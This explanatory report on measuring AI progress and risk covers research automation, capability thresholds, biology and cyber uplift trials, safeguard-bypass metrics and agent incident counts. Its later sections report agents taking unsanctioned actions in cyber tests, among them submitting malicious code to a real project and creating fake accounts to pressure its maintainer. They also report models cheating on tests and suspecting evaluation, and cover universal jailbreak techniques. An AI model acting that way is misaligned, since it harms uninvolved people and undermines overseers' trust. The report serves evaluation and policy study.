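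Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They worry more about an "overhang", in which researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force and a company could use them all at once when it ended. Kaplan would also track loss, but together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

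### How much of the research AI does

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If this makes progress much faster, regulators and safety researchers will have less time to react to each new model. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, but Anthropic published several measurements in *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
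| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 |
| Proposing a better next research step than the human did | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

None of these measures how fast AI is progressing. The last comes from 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. Claude also judged the results, both there and on the open-ended coding tasks. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos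 Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even an accurate figure for productivity would have to be converted into a figure for overall research speed. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Experiments may also have to wait for chips. METR carried out an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, so at least the company did not do the calculation itself.

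Oversight of AI agents is harder to quantify. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less often for a year, including on the most complex tasks. It interprets this as improvement, and the rise in successful sessions supports that view. But staff would also intervene less if they stopped paying attention. A regulator would also want to know the share of AI-written work that a person reviews and the number of times an agent circumvented a control.

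Computing budgets are easier to audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, convert the hours into a common unit, classify each job, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In a hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research to make models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on safeguards and 4% on other research. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, and 7% sits idle. A company that agreed to slow down might cut capability research and the work that produces training data from 66% to 20% combined, and use the freed chips to serve customers.

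The classification is the weak point. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they have no crisp definition. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Shares can also mislead, because a company that doubles its total computing and keeps the same percentages has doubled its capabilities research. The figures measure effort rather than progress, so a laboratory whose AI researchers find better algorithms could progress faster on a smaller share.

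### A threshold on the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues look only at how fast models improve, not at how the research gets done. They start from three companies' existing thresholds. OpenAI's applies if progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's applies if AI research automation plausibly brings two years' progress in one year. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number.

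The first two are closer than they look. Five times the normal speed for three months gives 15 months' progress, 12 more than usual. Twice the normal speed for a year gives 24 months' progress, which is also 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold at five times the trend for at least three months. In symbols, a company crosses it when

(C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old) ≥ 5 × r₀, with at least three months between the two models

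C is the score on a capability index, t is the release date, and r₀ is the baseline rate of improvement. For Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation goes like this:

- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161, 134 days later. That is about 43.6 points a year.
- From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days. The baseline is therefore about 16.4 points a year.
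- The ratio is 2.66, well short of five.

Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold. The required gain of 30 points is nearly as large as the 36-point gap on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, two models more than three years apart, although the two scales are not identical. Anterola and colleagues describe their threshold as a floor that every company should be able to accept, and it certainly demands little of companies.

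The rule misses steady fast progress. A company that improves at four times its baseline speed for a year gains 36 extra months of progress without triggering it. Another that improves at five times its baseline speed for three months gains only 12 extra months but does trigger it. A limit on cumulative extra progress, such as 12 months' worth within any year, would catch both. It would also be closer to the equivalence that the threshold came from.

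Who sets the baseline matters a great deal. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period, because a baseline that moved with recent results would hide a gradual acceleration. If a company doubled its speed every year and recalculated the baseline each time, the ratio would stay at two. They leave open whether the period should be 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and whether to use the company's own trend or the industry's. Those choices can change the result. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A baseline taken from OpenAI's models after its jump would be about twice as high as one taken before, so the company would have to reach ten times its original speed to cross the threshold. Companies that chose their own baselines would have an incentive to pick a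 fast period.

Using release dates is another weakness, because a delay in release lowers the ratio. A model that gains 25 points in 110 days has a ratio just above five, but if the company waits another 60 days to release it, the ratio falls to 3.3. These delays can be long. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December 2026 charts include internal models from August, September and November that it had not released, the last of them well ahead of its best public model. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but an outsider could confirm that date only with access to internal records.

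The test is also noisy over short periods. Epoch AI's intervals for leading models are wide enough that the older score could be three points too low and the newer one three points too high. Over three months, those errors would add about 1.5 to the ratio.

The choice of scale may matter most. Measured by OpenAI's pretraining loss, progress since February 2026 has been seven times faster than before, enough to cross a fivefold threshold. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no such acceleration. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, which loss does not capture. Until researchers understand the discrepancy, a legal trigger based on a break in the trend would depend heavily on which measure lawmakers chose.

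A break in the trend also doesn't show what caused it. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier, and not from AI agents speeding up research. Anterola and colleagues reply, in effect, that faster progress may justify precautions whatever its cause, since defences against misuse have less time to catch up. This is persuasive for a rule that requires a company to be examined more closely, but a rule that restricted the company because its research had become automated would need evidence of the automation.

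### What general capability leaves out about harm

Even a perfect index would rank models by their average capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index. High benchmark scores did not lead to reliable performance in this one workplace, and they may be no better at predicting how well models perform criminal tasks.

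Loss has the same limitation. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A developer could know that its next model will reach a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether it will be able to design a pathogen.

Averages also hide differences that matter for safety. Two models may both score 155, one because it is exceptional at mathematics and the other at laboratory biology. The index treats this difference as noise, although only the second model may need special precautions. Like any capability score, an index also leaves out how a model is released and what safeguards it has.

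A general measure can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first, and it does this better than training compute when a small training run produces a strong model. But it would miss some specialised systems. A model trained only to design proteins or viral genomes cannot attempt most of the benchmarks in a general index, so it would have no score.

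## How is help with biological and cyber attacks measured?

Developers and governments also test directly whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The cheapest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In the most realistic tests, researchers put people in a laboratory, give only some of them the model, and count how many succeed.

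### From exam questions to realistic tasks

In biology, question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test cover factual knowledge and short problems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperform experts on questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. But a question set can't show whether a beginner could keep cells alive or notice that the model's answer was wrong.

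The closest equivalent in computer security is a "capture the flag" task, in which a model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later, succeeds on 73% of them. These tasks are also narrow, since each tests a specific skill and a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

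In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and other specialists grade what they produce. This is closer to real use than a question set and can expose poor judgement that a question set would miss, but the graders have to guess how well the first specialists would have done without the model. In a simulated task, such as an attack on a practice network, the model either reaches the goal or fails, so graders have less room to disagree. A randomised uplift trial measures the model's contribution most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the model, and compare the results.

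Developers mostly use the simpler tests to decide when they need the more demanding ones. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" and set alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. A low score on easy questions is fairly good evidence that a model would be little help to an attacker, provided the testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. But leading models now get high scores, which are much weaker evidence that a model would help an attacker.

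### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public randomised trial of AI help with laboratory biology that could be misused. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were very short or had at most ten participants. This trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and few had much laboratory experience.

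The researchers gave all participants four hours of training in using AI models, then assigned 77 people to use models and 76 to work without them. Both groups could use internet resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The first group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help, largely apart from the effect of their safeguards.

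Participants worked alone on five tasks: pipetting, growing cells, molecular cloning, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave each person a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. People could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group a participant belonged to.

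The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: completion of all three core tasks, which were cell culture, cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62; P = 0.759) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

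The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, or to any single task, when the researchers counted all participants. The cell culture result was significant among regular attenders, but this is weaker evidence because the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups. Two other results also suggest a benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

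Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it suggests but does not establish a modest benefit.

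The participants' conversations with the models help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in the AI group placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

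### What the null result leaves open

The interval for the main outcome includes both a fall of three-quarters and a 2.6-fold rise. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models tripled the completion rate, to about 20%. Much smaller effects could matter. In the laboratory example, an uplift of a tenth of a percentage point produced 100 expected deaths a year once the weights were public, and no trial of a practical size could measure such a small change.

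The trial shows that in mid-2025, models with excellent scores on biology questions did not make beginners much more successful at lab work. Companies had to make decisions before they had this evidence. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally declared in May 2025, a month before the trial began, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower weapons threshold. It did so as a precaution.

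The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of the obstacles were physical, such as keeping samples sterile, and a better chatbot may not remove them. But the models also gave wrong sequences, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. People also get better at using AI. Because the trial tested novices, it provides no evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist or a well-funded team.

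Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session and in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator that waited for such a trial before every decision would always be relying on results from older models.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a pool of perhaps hundreds of such experts, and weapons at least as damaging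 as COVID-19.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to the model's system card of September 2026. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The evidence came largely from an exercise in which participants used the model on difficult scientific problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

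- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 thought so.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

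The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while the plans remained unworkable. Anthropic gave more weight to the unworkable plans, which seems reasonable for a threshold about replacing experts. The estimates of time saved are also less reliable than they seem, because they rest on people's opinions of what would have happened without the model. Such opinions changed between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

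Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic has not explained how high the numbers would have to be to change its conclusion. Each model does a little better than the last, and someone may eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on models showing poor strategic judgement and weak ideas in red-teaming, which might not last. Teams testing Mythos 5.2 also had trouble with the software around the model, so it might do better in a better product.

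Anthropic has become less sure of its conclusion that its models fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording shortly before the June decision. Under the earlier version, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, taken literally, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. Anthropic considered this reading a poor match for the danger it had in mind and revised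 the threshold in May. Mythos 5 did not meet the new version, but by Anthropic's own description it would have come close to meeting the old one.

The new wording is clearer, and replacing a scarce expert is a plausible route to disaster. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic now ignores other routes. He also argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold when a model is about to reach it. That criticism is fair, because a threshold commits a developer to very little if the developer can rewrite it at that point.

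As a remedy, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the two thresholds and letting partial evidence trigger them. Anthropic has already acted on partial evidence. It introduced protections aimed at both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. Fixed intermediate levels would let outsiders predict such decisions.

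### "The Last Ones"

Cyber attacks are easier to simulate than laboratory work because the whole attack takes place on computers. AISI built a practice network called "The Last Ones" that imitates a company's systems. The attack on this network has 32 steps and ends with the model taking over the network and stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

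*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model works as an agent, alternating between reasoning and running commands, with standard security-testing tools. Testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones and allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Software condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can continue through long attempts.

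Anterola and colleagues collected results for six models:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
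| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o's smaller token budget, a tenth of the size, explains little of the gap. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would still have left GPT-4o at fewer than three steps.

The figures for the two strongest models vary between tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first results, three completions for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed six, and now reports three for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, but they are enough to show an advance, because no model had finished the attack before Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done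 before.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). In August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

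### What an undefended network leaves out

Unlike a well-defended network, "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alert, according to AISI. Its network is also small, and the attacker starts inside it.

A real attacker first has to get in, perhaps by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in a system that faces the internet. Anterola and colleagues combine the two routes like this:

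Chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by trickery) × (1 − chance through a flaw)

Suppose there are two independent routes in and each works 10% of the time, which gives a 19% chance of getting in. If the model then completes the attack in 60% of cases and has a 10% chance of avoiding detection, its overall chance of success is about 1.1%. These values are invented, but they show that a score of 6 out of 10 may be much higher than the chance of robbing a particular company. However, software can attack many companies cheaply. With 100 independent targets like this one, the chance of at least one success is about 68%.

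The range can also understate the danger, because a criminal could step in when the model gets stuck and could buy more than 100 million tokens. The range doesn't test every cyber skill either. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development but found its lead in discovering new flaws less clear. They would therefore measure discovery separately, with tests on real software.

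### How three companies word their thresholds

The latest frameworks from Anthropic and Google date from 2026. OpenAI still applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to Astra in August 2026. That framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Replaces the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | None; Anthropic dropped an undefined category in February 2026 |
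| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model does all the engineering itself | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened critical systems without human help |
| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

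Google also has a "tracked" level below its biological threshold, for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

The companies measure help against different baselines, although their lower biological thresholds look alike. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A model slightly better than its 2023 predecessors might therefore give a lot of help by OpenAI's standard and very little by Anthropic's. Hong and colleagues' internet-only group comes close to Google's baseline, but researchers cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial using OpenAI's baseline.

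OpenAI and Google also define their cyber security thresholds differently. OpenAI's High level depends on capability. A model can reach it, for example, by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so its staff also have to judge how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do ("Can test results be converted into expected harm?" is a separate question). A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold before anyone has shown that it reaches Google's.

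### The same ability, with different consequences

Two releases in April 2026 show how developers' thresholds differ. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, so it added safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published its test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", and Anterola and colleagues argue that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result did not trigger any action under that policy.

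Anterola and colleagues consider GPT-5.5 a clear case of a model crossing a threshold. The cyber range results alone do not clearly show this, because a network without defenders is hardly a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI had to rely on other evidence or interpret its own definition of the threshold generously.

A company can have safeguards against a risk without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong biological and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, and expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. But Anthropic has made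 no cyber commitment that customers and regulators could hold it to, so it could relax its precautions without breaking its policy.

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company adopt the same minimum threshold for stronger safeguards, which is any full completion of "The Last Ones" within 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed it in the same month.

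## What do tests of behaviour, safeguards and incidents add?

A highly capable model may do little harm if its safeguards are strong. Fable 5.2, for example, would give a criminal much less help than Mythos 5.2, although both use the same underlying model. A weak model can also do more harm than a strong one. A chatbot that could never plan an attack can still give millions of people the wrong dose of a medicine or the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

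Capability scores don't measure these differences. Testers look for them by grading ordinary answers, trying to break safeguards, watching what agents do when nobody has asked them to misbehave, and counting incidents in real use. In the laboratory example, tests of refusals help estimate b, and attacks on the filters help estimate f.

### Hazard benchmarks

NIST, the US standards agency, lists 12 risks in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024). One is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others are mostly closer to everyday life:

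- confident false statements, which NIST calls "confabulation"
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- leaks of personal data
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- people trusting a system too much or misunderstanding it
- damage to the reliability of public information
- cyber attacks and security weaknesses
- infringement of intellectual property
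- environmental damage
- hidden faults in other companies' data and components

The profile suggests about 200 actions for managing these risks but sets no scores or limits. No single test could cover all the risks. Graders can look for hateful content by reading a model's answers, but they would need records of electricity use to measure environmental damage.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, turns part of such a list into a rating. Version 1.0, from 2024, works like this:

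1. Testers send a system about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret. The prompts cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice.
2. A group of AI models acts as graders and decides whether each response breaks a written standard.
3. The testers calculate the share of responses that break it.
4. They compare this share with that of a reference system, which combines results from two small open-weight models.

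A system rates "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference system. Fewer violations make it "Very Good", up to three times as many make it "Fair", and anything worse is "Poor". "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses. If the reference system breaks the standard in 2% of its responses, a system that does so in 0.8% is Very Good and one that does so in 7% is Poor. The Very Good system would still give 96 unacceptable answers in the test.

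Buyers can use the rating to compare products, but it doesn't measure harm, because a mild insult counts as much as usable instructions for a bomb. The prompts are single messages, so the test doesn't cover long conversations or agents. A system that refused everything would get an excellent rating, so testers should also report how often a system refuses harmless requests. Grading errors matter most at the top of the scale, where wrongly flagging 1% of harmless answers would keep even a perfect system from being rated "Excellent".

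### Error rates: chatbots and voting

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports an October 2026 test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions, which the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. At that rate, if a million voters each asked one such question, about 59,000 would get a potentially misleading answer.

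The average hides large differences between chatbots. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The average also gives a little-used chatbot as much weight as ChatGPT, so it is a poor estimate of how many voters got a wrong answer.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, saying that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Meta had similarly complained in 2024 that testers used Llama 2, a model for developers, while the public would use Meta AI (Proof News, *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With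 Inaccurate Election Information*).

The objection is legitimate in principle, because a model and a consumer product can behave differently. But other companies build products on the developer interface, so test results from it matter to their customers. Testers can measure the difference by asking the same questions through the interface and the consumer product and publishing the error rate for each.

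Other studies of the same subject produced very different figures. States United, an elections nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google AI in early 2026 for its *AI and Elections*. Forum AI tested four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government reported the results in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Study | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
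| States United | A factual error that researchers could verify | 0% |
| States United | An incomplete list of candidates for governor (ChatGPT only) | 88.9% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Dewey Square Group | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
| Dewey Square Group | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

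The studies used different questions and products, but much of the difference clearly comes from how they defined failure. The 0% came a few months after States United had found error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. During the second round, Google AI began answering many election questions with nothing but links, which made up at least 79 of the 402 responses. Google's product avoided some errors by answering less, since a list of links can't state a wrong deadline.

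An error rate, like uplift, needs a baseline. Voters without a chatbot would probably use a search engine, which also makes mistakes. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

### How long safeguards hold

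For more dangerous requests, testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The simplest measure of their results is:

Attack success rate = attempts that obtain prohibited help ÷ all attempts

The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on the attackers. A product may block 99% of a published list of old attacks but fail within a day against specialists who adapt to its refusals. Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, since an answer may get past a filter and still be too vague to use.

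Time-to-bypass is the number of hours that skilled testers need to find a way past a model's safeguards. They often look for a "universal" bypass, one that works on almost any prohibited request. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the time its testers needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Time-to-bypass is closer to the effort a criminal would need to make, but it applies only to the first criminal. If someone publishes the method, others can copy it in minutes. A developer should therefore also measure how quickly it notices and closes a new bypass.

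Both measures can become outdated as soon as a new attack appears. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses against even the best-defended systems. This technique could have bypassed a product that had resisted human experts for 40 hours a month earlier, even though the product had not changed. A low attack success rate is evidence only about the attacks in the test. A law that relied on such a rate would need to give the result an expiry date and require a new test after any major new attack.

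Safeguards on downloadable models must also withstand retraining by users. In October 2026, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". For these models, the useful measure is how much data, skill and computing power a user needs to restore the missing ability.

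### What a misconduct rate measures

Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop users with bad intentions, but an agent can also do damage while working for a user who means no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two practice networks. AISI left internet access on and turned off the developers' cyber filters, to see the models' full abilities. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

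In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 11% to 35%, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI could not say how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions.

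Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, followed up for AISI with two simulated experiments. In the first, they resumed the original task just as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In the second, they put eight models through 100 new scenarios. The results for Mythos 5 were very uneven:

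| Test of Mythos 5 | What counted as misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs, live internet | Any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% (9 of 43) |
| 100 simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Resumed task, 16 edits pointing to a real maintainer | Continuing the attack | 100% of observed samples |
| Same, plus an explicit instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack | 12% (3 of 25) |

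The resumed task began with the attack already under way, so it measured whether Mythos 5 would stop, not how often it would start. None of these figures is therefore the probability that it will misbehave in an office. Evidence of a real victim did not stop Mythos 5, but an explicit prohibition usually did. The test also shows that a developer can't rely on asking a model what it would do. After about four edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It attacked anyway, and five of the other six models in this experiment frequently did the same.

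A rate is more useful for comparing models in the same scenarios. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of samples, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. The figures would have been higher under a stricter definition of misconduct that included developing and testing an attack on an outsider, which every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes did.

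GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable successor or an easier target could produce a worse result. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring. But newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

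Misconduct rates add information that capability scores lack. Mythos 5.1, released after Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of samples. AISI separately analysed cheating on cyber tests and found that every model cheated sometimes, but that more capable models did not clearly cheat more. A regulator could reasonably restrict a model's use as an unsupervised agent because of a 60% rate, but could not use that rate to forecast the number of attacks.

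### Counting incidents

Incidents outside planned tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to count. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). AISI also counted 19 for July, but these were individual actions in ten runs over four days. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the whole AISI episode as one incident. An attack by OpenAI's models could count as one incident or five, because TechSpot reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts on four other services.

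OpenAI's 19 cases also lack a denominator. Its agents may have worked for a million hours or a billion in the same period. A company that never looks for incidents will report none. A high count can mean that a company's agents behave badly, that customers use them a lot, that its staff search the logs carefully, or that it publishes what they find.

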